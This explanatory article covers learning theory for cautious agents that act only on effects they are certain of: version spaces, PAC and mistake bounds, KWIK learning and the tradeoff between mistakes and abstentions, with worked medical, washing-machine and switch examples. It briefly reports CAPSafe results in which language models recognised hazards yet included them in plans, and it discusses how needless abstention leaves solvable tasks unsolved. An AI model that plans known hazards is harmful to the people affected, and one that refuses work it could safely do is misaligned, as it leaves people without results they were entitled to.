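# Agents that act only on effects they are certain of, and what the caution costs

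## Acting only on known effects: the idea and its vocabulary

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from experience what those actions do. Most such agents act on their best guess. A stricter kind acts only when its observations determine what the action will do. Otherwise it abstains, which means it declines to predict or act, and perhaps waits or asks someone. Computer scientists have studied such learners since the 1980s, at first as programs that may answer "I don't know" and later also as planners for settings where a failed action would be too harmful to risk.

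*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems to a computer.) A program that plans treatments can give a flu medicine, which cures the flu but causes an allergic reaction in patients with a particular rare blood type. Suppose the program has records of many treatments, but none of patients with that blood type. Then a patient who has it comes in with flu. The medicine worked every time in the records, but the records would be the same whether or not it was dangerous to this patient.

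### States, actions and hypotheses

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. A case like this one can be described with four yes-or-no facts: the patient has flu, the patient has the rare blood type, the patient is having an allergic reaction, and the medicine is in stock. A *literal* is one of these facts or its negation, so four facts make eight literals. A *state* specifies whether each fact is true or false, so there are sixteen possible states.

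An *action* has preconditions and effects. The *preconditions* are the literals that must hold before the agent can take the action at all; here, the medicine must be in stock. An *effect* is a change that the action makes. Mordoch and colleagues write each effect as a pair ⟨c, e⟩, meaning that if c holds when the agent acts, e holds afterwards. The flu medicine has two:

- ⟨true, no flu⟩
- ⟨rare blood type, allergic reaction⟩

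The first half of each pair is the *antecedent*. The cure has the trivial antecedent "true", so it happens in every state. The reaction is a *conditional effect* because its antecedent is nontrivial.

Antecedents are easy to confuse with preconditions. If a precondition fails, the agent cannot carry out the action. If an antecedent holds that the agent has never met before, the action still goes through, but it leaves the world in a state the agent did not expect. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, give the everyday example of a robot that wipes a stained plate with a sponge to clean it, but makes the plate worse if the sponge is already dirty.

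The agent starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible rules it is prepared to consider, rather than with the list of effects. A small class might contain four hypotheses: the drug causes a reaction in everyone, in nobody, only in people with the rare blood type, or only in people without it. If one patient with ordinary blood takes the drug and has no reaction, that eliminates "everyone" and "only people without it". Learning theorists call the set of surviving hypotheses the version space. More ordinary patients will never separate the two survivors, because both predict no reaction for every ordinary patient and differ only on patients with the rare blood type. So the agent can predict that an ordinary patient will have no reaction, but it abstains for the patient with the rare type who has just come in. The symbol for abstaining is ⊥, which *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman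 and Walsh, 2008) uses for the answer "I don't know".

All of this assumes that the truth is one of the four hypotheses. A learning problem is *realizable* when the truth belongs to the hypothesis class. Realizability is a substantial assumption, and it fails when Mordoch and colleagues vary their flu example so that the reaction also strikes patients who are short of sleep, which none of the four hypotheses mentions. An agent whose records cover only well-rested patients would give the drug to a tired patient with ordinary blood, because every surviving hypothesis would wrongly predict that it was safe.

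### Two ways to fail

An agent in this position can act on a wrong prediction. For example, it might give the drug expecting only a cure, and the patient might have a reaction. It can also refuse an action that would have worked, leaving the patient with the rare blood type ill even though the drug would have done no harm.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that founded much of modern learning theory, already treated these two failures differently. Let f be the true rule and g the rule that the learner produces, each giving 1 for "yes". Valiant's definition has two parts:

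- g(v) = 1 implies f(v) = 1, for every case v without exception;
- the cases where f gives 1 and g does not have a total probability of at most 1/h, where h is a number that the user can raise by letting the learner run longer.

If "yes" means "this patient can have the drug", the learner is like a cautious doctor who never approves a dangerous treatment but occasionally withholds a good one. Valiant called this one-sided error. He acknowledged that he could rule out wrong approvals only because the classes of rules in his paper allowed it. For other classes, a learner may have to tolerate both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

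In planning, the same split appears between two kinds of learned model. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, call a model *sound* if it never lets the agent take a wrong step. They describe sound models as pessimistic because such models often rule out plans that would have worked. *Complete* models are at the optimistic end. If a plan exists, a complete model will contain one, but in general the plans it produces are not valid.

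Which failure is worse depends on the job. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) motivates the pessimistic choice with the example of a team of nano-robots that deliver drugs inside a human body. The robots probably cannot replan if their first plan fails, so that plan has to work. This rules out trial and error, so the agent must learn from records of what others did.

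Instead of abstaining when it is uncertain, the agent that Jewett and colleagues built seeks out the actions for which its hypotheses predict the most different outcomes, because it learns most from them. They compared it with Conditional-SAM, the cautious algorithm of Mordoch and colleagues, giving each 100 actions of experience. In one of the six test domains, Conditional-SAM solved 10 percent of the tasks and the exploring agent solved 70 percent. In another, Conditional-SAM solved none and the exploring agent solved 96 percent. Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's low scores to its strict safety threshold, which requires more data than 100 actions supplied. The comparison slightly favors the exploring agent, since a bad outcome during learning only used up one action from its budget. Still, it shows that needless refusal is also a failure, because it leaves solvable tasks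 unsolved.

Some current designs classify actions by the consequences of a mistake. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a planner for robots on the Moon may start an irreversible action only when physical measurements have established its preconditions. It may try a reversible action on an assumption alone, because a false assumption then leaves the physical state intact and the robot loses only a bounded amount of time. *MetaAct* (2026) makes a similar point about scoring executable rules that block the actions of language-model agents. Where actions are irreversible, a false block and a missed block can have very different consequences.

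### The agent that never acts

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" only when the true answer is yes and "no" only when it is no. The program may also output "I don't know". They point out that a learner can meet this definition without looking at any examples, by producing a program that always outputs "I don't know". Such a program never makes a wrong prediction, but it is useless.

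Real algorithms start out unable to act. Stern and Juba prove that every plan from their cautious planner will work. They also note that if the planner has no recorded plans to learn from, it has no actions available and can't solve any problems. The theorem still holds in that case, because the planner produces no plan that could fail.

A guarantee against wrong actions means little without a statement of how much the agent can still do. Rivest and Sloan also require their learner to be *useful*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program it produces outputs "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of cases, where the user picks δ and ε as small as they like. Its *coverage*, the share of cases in which an abstaining learner gives an answer, must then be above 1 − ε. They give an example from American tax law. A program learning who counts as a taxpayer's dependent need not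 have an answer about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, but it must output "I don't know" rather than misclassify her.

A program with high coverage can still abstain on every member of a small group. If one patient in two thousand has the rare blood type, a program with 99.9 percent coverage may abstain on all such patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a patient when the program abstains, which coverage does not measure.

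### What the usual guarantees promise

Learning theory has two standard yardsticks for a learner that always answers, and neither of them rules out the mistake in the flu case.

The older of the two grew out of Valiant's paper and is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner sees random examples from a fixed, unknown distribution and then outputs a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution. Rivest and Sloan explain that the definition allows for ε because nature may contain bizarre cases too improbable to reasonably expect the rule to get right, and for δ because there is always a small chance that the training examples were unrepresentative.

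Valiant uses an urn containing marbles of S different kinds to illustrate what random examples can teach. He shows that after 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the probability is greater than 1 − 1/h that the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1/h of the urn. If the marbles are patients of ten kinds and h = 100, the formula gives about 2,900 patients. After that many, one can be 99 percent sure that the kinds missing from the records make up less than 1 percent of all patients. The rare blood type accounts for well under 1 percent, so a rule that gives the drug to everyone would pass a PAC test with ε = 0.01, even if the learner had never seen the patients it harms. If the program then moves to a region where the blood type is common, the distribution changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

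*Mistake bounds* assume no distribution over cases. In Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), cases arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each one and then finds out whether it was right. The bound limits the total number of mistakes over any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. One simple method, the halving algorithm, takes a majority vote among the hypotheses that fit every case so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with N hypotheses makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With the four hypotheses about the flu drug, it makes at most two.

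Two mistakes in a whole career is an excellent record, unless one of them kills somebody, and the bound gives no control over when they happen. Littlestone says the adversary's freedom makes it impossible to know how early the learner will err, since the same case could repeat any number of times before an unfamiliar one appears. For example, a learner might see a thousand ordinary patients before one with a rare blood type. If two hypotheses are left and they disagree about that patient, the halving algorithm still makes a prediction, breaking the tie arbitrarily.

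*reliable prediction*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend), argues that both kinds of guarantee are too weak for high-stakes settings. In those settings, new cases do not always resemble the training data, and a single wrong prediction can be catastrophic. The page calls for predictors that either get the answer right or indicate that they might not. In the flu case, such a predictor would abstain on the tie.

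### Unknown effects and known bad effects

Suppose the records now grow to include patients with the rare blood type, all of whom had the reaction. The program may well still withhold the drug from the next such patient, but now because the drug's effect is known to be bad, whereas before the effect was unknown. The theory of abstaining agents deals only with the earlier kind of refusal, which is due to a lack of evidence.

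The literature sometimes conflates predicting an action's effects accurately with preventing harm. Mordoch and colleagues write in their introduction that a safe action model "would never permit" giving the medicine in the allergic cases. But their formal definition lets the agent take any action that is truly applicable and whose resulting state the model predicts exactly, which includes a treatment with a correctly predicted allergic reaction. Protecting the patient therefore depends on the goal. The planner will not choose the drug for this patient if the goal is "no flu and no allergic reaction", but it may if the goal is only "no flu", even though the model predicts the reaction.

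An action that is "safe" in this line of work can therefore still do harm. Mordoch and colleagues note that other fields use the word differently, such as safe reinforcement learning, where it often means keeping some measure of the current state from falling below a threshold. They defend their own usage by arguing that exact predictions let a planner enforce ordinary safety rules and ensure that the rules still hold when the agent acts. That defence seems fair, provided someone supplies the rules.

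An agent can be given the rules and still fail to follow them. *CAPSafe* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models recognize and avoid hazards when they plan for embodied agents. Several models identified more than 91 percent of unsafe actions when they judged one action at a time. Qwen3-32B had the best overall score on single actions, but its safety rate was only about 52 percent when it had to produce whole plans. Those models could recognize the hazards but still included them in their plans. This problem is different from not knowing what an action will do, and more observations of the action's effects would not fix it. For the agent with the two surviving hypotheses, a single record of how one patient with the rare blood type responded to the drug would be enough to settle which is right, if anyone could get it without first putting such a patient at risk.

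## Certainty as agreement among hypotheses

The agent in the flu example abstained where its two surviving hypotheses disagreed. Tom Mitchell developed the general theory of version spaces in papers of 1977 and 1982. Let H be the hypothesis class, and suppose the learner has seen inputs x₁, …, xₘ with their correct answers y₁, …, yₘ. The version space is

V = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to m}.

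New observations can remove hypotheses from V but never add any. Under the *unanimity rule*, the learner answers a new input x only if every hypothesis in V gives the same answer for x, and outputs ⊥ otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this the consistent selective strategy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

### Why no error-free rule answers more often

If the problem is realizable, the true rule stays in V because it fits every observation. So whenever all of V agrees about x, the true rule gives that same answer, and the learner is right.

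The learner cannot safely answer more often. Suppose another rule answers for an input x on which two hypotheses in V disagree. Its answer must conflict with at least one of them, and if that hypothesis is true, the learner could have seen the same observations and would have given the same wrong answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener make this precise for random data by constructing a world in which the conflicting hypothesis is true, x appears with a small probability ε, and the inputs already observed share the remaining probability equally. The learner has some chance of drawing the same sample in that world, and it would then err on x.

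This theorem only covers rules that must be right in every world the class allows. A rule that tolerates a small risk of error can answer many more inputs. The theorem still bears on the common practice of rejecting inputs whose confidence score falls below a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the best error-free rule does not have this form. For linear classifiers, which divide yes from no with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the usual score is the distance from the dividing line. They improved on this method by accepting every input on which the surviving hypotheses were unanimous, whatever its score.

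The *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs on which the hypotheses in V disagree. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states that the best coverage an error-free learner can have is one minus the probability of that region.

The learner can apply the rule without listing V. It adds x to its records with the answer "yes" and searches for a hypothesis that fits all the records, then does the same with "no". If both searches succeed, it abstains. If only one succeeds, it gives the answer used in that search. For linear classifiers, each search is a standard test of whether a line can separate two sets of points, which has fast algorithms.

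### Eight inputs worked by hand

Suppose a household robot is learning when a washing machine will start. It can observe three features: whether the door is shut, whether the tap is open and whether the drum is loaded. Its hypothesis class consists of *conjunctions*, rules whose conditions must all hold. For each feature, a conjunction can require it to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3³ = 27 rules. A self-contradictory conjunction, equivalent to "never starts", brings the total to 28.

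Because some of these rules are stricter than others, V can be stored compactly as two boundaries. One boundary is the most pessimistic surviving hypothesis, which predicts a start in the fewest cases. The other consists of the most optimistic surviving hypotheses. Any conjunction between the two also fits the data. Before the first observation, the pessimistic boundary is "never starts" and the optimistic boundary is "always starts".

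Aineto and Scala give rules for updating both. After a success, the learner deletes from the pessimistic conjunction every condition that did not hold at the time. After a failure, it adds to the optimistic conjunction a condition that would have excluded the failure, chosen from those still in the pessimistic one. Here are three observations:

1. *Door shut, tap open, drum loaded: the machine starts.* The pessimistic boundary becomes "door shut, tap open and drum loaded". Any of those three conditions may still be unnecessary, so eight hypotheses survive.
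2. *Door shut, tap open, drum empty: it starts.* A loaded drum is not required. The pessimistic boundary becomes "door shut and tap open", and four hypotheses survive.
3. *Door open, tap open, drum empty: it does not start.* This eliminates "always starts" and "tap open". The optimistic boundary becomes "door shut", and two hypotheses survive.

| Door | Tap | Drum | "Door shut" | "Door shut and tap open" | Learner's output |
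|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | open | loaded | yes | yes | yes (observed) |
| shut | open | empty | yes | yes | yes (observed) |
| shut | closed | loaded | yes | no | ⊥ |
| shut | closed | empty | yes | no | ⊥ |
| open | open | loaded | no | no | no |
| open | open | empty | no | no | no (observed) |
| open | closed | loaded | no | no | no |
| open | closed | empty | no | no | no |

Three observations have settled six of the eight inputs, including three that the robot has never seen. Trying the machine once with the door shut and the tap closed would settle the other two.

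The third observation was lucky because only the door could explain the failure. If the robot had tried the machine with the door open and the tap closed, either could have caused the failure. The optimistic boundary would then contain two hypotheses, "door shut" and "tap open", and the robot would be sure of only four inputs. For conjunctions, the pessimistic boundary never holds more than one hypothesis, but the optimistic boundary can hold several.

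A robot that saw only successes could never eliminate the hypothesis "always starts", so it could never be certain of a "no". This matters little if the robot only needs to know whether it may act, because it holds back on both "no" and ⊥. It can ignore the optimistic boundary and act wherever the pessimistic conjunction is satisfied. Cautious planners use this shortcut when they learn the preconditions of actions.

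### Keeping every candidate

Rivest and Sloan used version spaces to build a learner that is both reliable and useful. They wanted it to learn rules too complicated to pick up from examples alone, so they gave it a teacher who breaks each rule into small steps and teaches one step per lesson. In one example, a simplified definition of a taxpayer's dependent has seven steps. Each step uses "and" or "or" to join two items, which are either basic features, such as being in college, or the results of earlier steps.

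In each lesson the teacher labels examples only for the current step, so the learner has to work out the earlier steps itself. If it settled on one plausible formula for each earlier step, a mistake in one could corrupt everything after it. Sloan (1989) recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*, that he was stuck on this problem until Rivest asked, "why not just keep all the possibilities for the right function?" The learner therefore keeps every formula that fits, and it discards a new example unless all the candidates for each earlier step agree on it. The finished program likewise outputs "I don't know" when the candidates disagree. It can also identify the step on which they disagree, so the learner can ask the teacher for more help with that step.

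A learner that keeps all the candidate formulas needs more examples. An ordinary PAC learner picks one formula, so only that formula's errors count. If the learner keeps K formulas and abstains wherever any two of them differ, each formula's errors can add to the abstentions. Rivest and Sloan therefore divide the permitted error by K, which raises the number of examples roughly in proportion to K. This is manageable in the tax example because the last step has only a little over 600 possible formulas.

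For some larger classes, reliable and useful learning requires too many examples to be practical, even when the rules are very simple. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that for conjunctions without negated conditions, the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

A learner that answers only when its remaining hypotheses agree can need far more examples than one that tolerates some error. Suppose a machine runs only if all twenty of its switches are on. The learner doesn't know this, and considers every rule of the form "these switches must be on". Each example it sees has exactly ten switches on, chosen at random, so the machine never runs. For any setting of ten switches that the learner has not yet seen, the hypothesis "these ten must be on" predicts that the machine will run. This hypothesis fits all the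 data, because it predicts a failure for every other choice of ten. The learner can rule it out only by seeing that setting. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten switches from twenty, and the learner needs about 550,000 random examples before it can answer for 95 percent of them. The standard PAC bound guarantees an error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence after about 340 examples.

All the answers missing here are "no", so an agent that only wants to know when it may act would lose nothing by abstaining. But if an agent needs to know what will *not* happen, for example that a valve will stay shut, abstaining leaves it without the answer it needs.

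Kivinen also showed that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles, rules that answer "yes" for the points inside some rectangle. If the true rectangle lies where no data ever fall, every observed point is a "no", but around any unseen point one can still draw a rectangle small enough to exclude all the observed ones. The number of examples needed stays high even if the data are spread uniformly. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) write in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* that results like these had led researchers to mostly abandon the model in favor of PAC learning by the early 1990s.

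### How many examples unanimity needs

El-Yaniv and Wiener took the model up again in 2010 under the name "perfect learning". (*Selective classification* is their term for classification with an option to reject.) Their main positive result covers any finite class H over a set of possible inputs X. After m random examples, the unanimity rule makes no errors, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · ( (ln 2) · min{|H|, |X|} + ln(1/δ) ).

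They set beside it the standard PAC bound for a learner that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (1/m) · ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) ).

Both the abstentions and the errors shrink in proportion to 1/m. But the first bound contains the size of the class, where the second contains only its logarithm. Suppose the user wants 95 percent confidence, and there are more possible inputs than hypotheses:

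| Hypotheses in the class | Examples for error of at most 5% | Examples for no errors and at least 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 200 | about 13,900 |
| 2,000 | about 210 | about 27,800 |
| 1,000,000 | about 340 | about 13.9 million |

The gap comes from what each proof has to rule out. The PAC proof only has to rule out each bad hypothesis, and there are at most |H| of those. The unanimity proof has to rule out every *set* of hypotheses that would leave too large a region of disagreement. There can be 2^|H| such sets, and the logarithm of that number is |H| ln 2. If a thousand hypotheses survive, each wrong on a different rare case, a PAC learner uses only one of them and is wrong on only one of those cases, while the unanimity learner abstains on all thousand.

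El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no better proof could make the number of examples needed grow only with the logarithm of the class size. They use a class in which each hypothesis answers "yes" for one input and "no" for all the others. For such a class with 1,000 members, their lower bound implies that no error-free learner can guarantee 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence for every distribution of cases from fewer than about 2,500 examples. That is less than 13,900, but it is still proportional to the size of the class.

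When there are fewer inputs than hypotheses, the bound uses the number of inputs instead. This helps little, because a learner that memorizes its examples and answers only when one recurs satisfies the same bound.

Many classes used in practice are infinite, and for these there may be no guarantee at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener place points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with the true dividing line running through the gap. A new point on an arc sticks out a little beyond its neighbors, so some line that fits the data puts it on the wrong side. The learner's coverage is therefore zero after any finite number of examples.

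More favorable data give better results. If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in d dimensions, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly like (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener regard this as a strong sign that perfect learning could be useful in practice. That seems reasonable for two features, where the expression is about 4 percent at a million examples, ignoring constants. With ten features the numerator is (log m)¹⁰⁰, and the bound is uninformative for any feasible number of examples.

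For inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Hopkins and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows like (1/ε) to the power (d + 1)/2, where ε is the share of inputs on which the learner abstains. In nine dimensions, halving the abstentions takes about 32 times as many examples. If the learner can choose which inputs to ask about, it still takes about 16 times as many. It helps far more to let the learner also ask which of two inputs the true rule scores higher, as when a doctor judges which of two patients is more at risk. For well-behaved distributions, error-free learning then takes at most a logarithmic factor more data than PAC learning.

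### One eccentric hypothesis

In the washing machine example, three observations settled six inputs. Adding one rule to the class, for a total of 29, leaves the robot unable to generalize from them. The rule is that the machine starts in every case except when the door is open, the tap is open and the drum is empty. Nobody would propose it, but it fits all three observations. It also predicts that the machine will start in the three door-open cases the robot has not tried, so the robot must now abstain on those and can answer only for the three inputs it has already seen.

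In this case, one more trial with the door open would fix the problem. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey by Balsubramani (2015), describes a class of hypotheses for which such a small fix would not work. As in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each hypothesis predicts "yes" for exactly one input, and the inputs are all the strings of n zeros and ones. This is like a lock with an unknown code. For any untried code, one hypothesis predicts that the lock will open and all the others predict that it will not. With twenty binary digits, that can be one against more than a million, and the learner still abstains. In the worst case, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is certain. A learner that predicts "no" until it is proved wrong makes at most one mistake.

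The learner can't ignore the lone hypothesis, even though a sensible person would, because its guarantee covers every world in the class, including the one where that hypothesis is true. In the lock example, one of the million hypotheses is true, and the learner has no evidence about which. In the flu drug example, the true hypothesis was an eccentric one, that the drug harms only people with one rare blood type. To dismiss such a hypothesis, the learner would have to judge some hypotheses more probable than others before seeing any data, and its guarantee would then be only as good as those judgments.

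The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the designer's choice of class. If the robot considered all 256 possible rules for three features, then for any input it had not seen, half of the surviving rules would predict a start and half would not, so it would never generalize. Sloan makes a similar point about learning in general, that if any set of cases could be the right one, and all sets were equally likely, the learner would have no basis for induction. So the designer has to narrow the class before the data arrive. The 28 conjunctions let the robot answer six inputs out of eight because they leave out the other 228 rules. If the machine follows one of those, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer.

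## Learners that must say when they do not know

The sample sizes that El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out for unanimous hypotheses hold when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. An agent breaks this assumption because its actions affect which cases it meets next. A delivery robot that has only worked on the ground floor may meet one staircase after another on its first day upstairs. Li and colleagues designed the KWIK ("knows what it knows") model for such learners. The model assumes nothing about where the cases come from and puts a fixed limit on how often the learner may abstain.

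### The rules of the model

The learner and its environment both have the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks the true rule f from H and keeps it hidden. Then these steps repeat:

1. The environment picks an input x. It may pick the most awkward one available, given everything the learner has done so far.
2. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ, or abstains with ⊥.
3. If the learner predicts, ŷ must be within ε of the true output f(x). One prediction further off than that makes the whole run a failure.
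4. If the learner abstains, it observes the true output, either exactly or with random noise.

A KWIK learner may fail a run with probability at most δ, and it may abstain at most B(ε, δ) times in a run. Li and colleagues want B to be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. When outputs are yes or no and observations are exact, ε and δ are not needed, and every prediction must be correct.

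The bound B excludes the useless program that always outputs "I don't know". It is also stricter than a requirement of high coverage. A program with 99.9 percent coverage can abstain a thousand times in every million cases for as long as it runs, whereas a KWIK learner with B = 50 can abstain at most fifty times in total. Those abstentions can come at any time, as with the mistakes that Littlestone's bounds limit.

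| Model | Who picks the inputs | When the learner sees the true output | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | a fixed distribution | during an initial training period | the share of later answers that are wrong |
| Mistake bound | an adversary | after each mistake | the total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | an adversary | after each abstention | the total number of abstentions, with no wrong answers |

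Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing wherever it would have abstained, since at worst every guess is wrong. Balsubramani therefore describes KWIK as a strict restriction of the mistake-bound model. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can lead to a far larger bound, as the rules for a machine with twenty switches will show.

A KWIK learner also does not choose its inputs, and it asks only about those it receives. According to *reliable prediction*, learners that choose their own questions may ask people "weird" ones that teach the learners little.

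### A route with unknown costs

Li and colleagues introduce the model with an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network from a start to a goal, each time by one of three routes. Each edge of the network carries a list of three numbers, which the agent can read in advance. The cost of crossing an edge is a weighted sum of its three numbers. The weights are 1, 2 and 0 for every edge, so an edge marked [1, 1, 1] costs 3. The agent does not know the weights, but it observes the cost of each edge as it crosses.

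On its first trip the agent takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges, at a cost of 13. On this trip it sees that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary learner would look for weights that fit these observations. The weights 1, 1 and 1 do, and they imply a cost of 14 for both the top and the bottom route. An agent using these weights would therefore keep to the middle route forever and never discover that the top one costs only 12.

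A KWIK learner works out which costs the two observations determine. The bottom route includes an edge marked [0, 1, 1]. Since [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2, which brings the bottom route's total to 14. The top route includes edges marked [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed lists can produce, so the learner outputs ⊥ for them. The agent assumes for now that these edges cost nothing, which makes the top route look better, so it tries that route. It finds that the edges do cost nothing, and it can now solve for all three weights and predict every cost in the network.

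The learner abstains only when an edge's list is linearly independent of the lists it has already observed. At most d lists of d numbers can be linearly independent, so the learner abstains at most d times. The weights here have infinitely many possible values, but three abstentions are enough to determine them.

### From three abstentions to a million

Two simple methods work for any finite problem with exact observations. In memorization, the learner abstains the first time it sees each input, records the output and repeats it afterwards, so it abstains at most |X| times, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Enumeration is the unanimity rule for version spaces, in which the learner predicts only when all the hypotheses consistent with its observations agree. The output it observes after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so it abstains at most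 |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

Li and colleagues compare memorization and enumeration using the example of a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner wants to predict from the group in the bar whether there will be a fight. With 20 regulars there are 2²⁰ possible groups, so memorization could take over a million abstentions. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration takes at most 379. In practice it takes fewer, because one observation can rule out many pairs. For example, if only one regular is in the bar and there is no fight, that person is not the instigator, which eliminates 19 of the 380 pairs.

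Some infinite classes have very small bounds on the number of abstentions. Suppose a beacon is hidden somewhere on a plane, and the learner must predict its distance from any given point. When the learner abstains, it receives the true distance, which places the beacon on a circle around that point. A second abstention gives a second circle, and the two circles usually cross at two possible positions. Both positions are equally far from any point on the line through the two circles' centers, so the learner can predict the distance from any point on that line. A third abstention, at a point off the line, determines the beacon's position.

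Noise makes learning slower. If the learner must estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, each abstention buys it one toss. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at most

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

tosses, rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 185. For ε = 0.01 it is about 18,400. If the learner could observe the probability directly, one abstention would do. For the weighted sums in the network, Li and colleagues report that noise raises the bound from d to roughly d³/ε⁴.

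Learners for simple problems can also be combined into a learner for a harder one. Suppose the designer does not know whether an output is the input's distance from an unknown point on a line or a linear function of the input. The combined learner runs one KWIK learner for each possibility and abstains if either abstains or if they disagree. In an example from Li and colleagues, the combined learner first observes that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4. For input 1, the distance learner then predicts 3 and the linear learner predicts 5/3. The combined learner abstains, observes 3 and discards the linear learner. With k learners, the number of abstentions is at most the sum of their separate bounds plus k − 1, because each disagreement removes at least one learner.

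### Why conjunctions are hard

The learner needed about half a million random examples for the machine that runs only if all twenty of its switches are on. In the KWIK model, an adversary picks the examples, and it can again choose to show only settings with exactly ten switches on. The machine might still run for any setting the learner has not yet seen, so the learner has to abstain C(20, 10) = 184,756 times, once for each way to choose ten switches from twenty. With forty switches the number is about 138 billion. Li and colleagues state a weaker lower bound, proportional to 2^(n/2) for n features, which also grows exponentially.

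An adversary can force more abstentions by showing the settings in order of how many switches are on, starting with none. By the time a setting S appears, every hypothesis that requires fewer switches has been eliminated. The answer "no" for S therefore eliminates exactly one more hypothesis, the one that requires just the switches in S. The learner abstains 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 times and can answer only the last setting, with all the switches on. This is exactly |H| − 1 abstentions, almost as many as if the learner had only memorized answers.

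A learner that can guess has a much easier task. It predicts "no" whenever it is uncertain, which means following the pessimistic boundary from the washing machine example. The first unexpected run leaves at most twenty conditions in that boundary, and each later one removes at least one more. Li and colleagues give a limit of n + 1 mistakes, or 21 for this machine. The limit also covers rules that require some switches to be off. The guessing learner makes no mistakes on the adversary's sequence of ten-switch settings.

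All 21 of its possible mistakes are cases where it answers "no" and the truth is "yes". If "yes" means that an action would have worked, each mistake is a missed opportunity. But if "yes" means that a machine will start while somebody is cleaning its blades, each mistake could injure someone, and the designer may well prefer a learner that abstains.

### Letting a few mistakes through

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. Most real mistakes carry a finite penalty. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) asked how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it is allowed to make k mistakes.

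Their learner sees the true output after every round, whether it predicted or abstained. Seeing the output after a prediction doesn't help a learner that may make no mistakes. Such a learner predicts only when all its hypotheses give the same output, so a confirmed prediction eliminates none of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses with yes-or-no outputs, and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the smaller group has fewer than 100 members (the square root of 10,000), the learner goes with the majority. Otherwise it abstains. Before the first mistake, each abstention eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, because both groups are at least that large, so the learner abstains at most 100 times. If it then makes its one mistake, the correct hypothesis was in the smaller group, and fewer than 100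 hypotheses survive. The learner switches to enumeration, abstaining whenever the survivors disagree, which adds fewer than 100 abstentions. The total is at most about 200, while a learner allowed no mistakes could need 9,999.

Sayedi and colleagues connect this to an old puzzle about using two identical eggs to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only sure method is to go up one floor at a time, which corresponds to enumeration. With two, you can skip floors with the first egg and, if it breaks, use the second to check the floors in between. If the skips get shorter on the way up, 14 drops are enough for a building of 100 floors. Adjusting the learner's threshold in the same way reduces the 200 abstentions to about 141.

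For k mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues prove a bound of (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found a tighter one. It is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

and it counts mistakes and abstentions together. For 10,000 hypotheses the two bounds come out as follows:

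| Mistakes permitted | Abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes plus abstentions (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 |
| 5 | 27 | 15 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |

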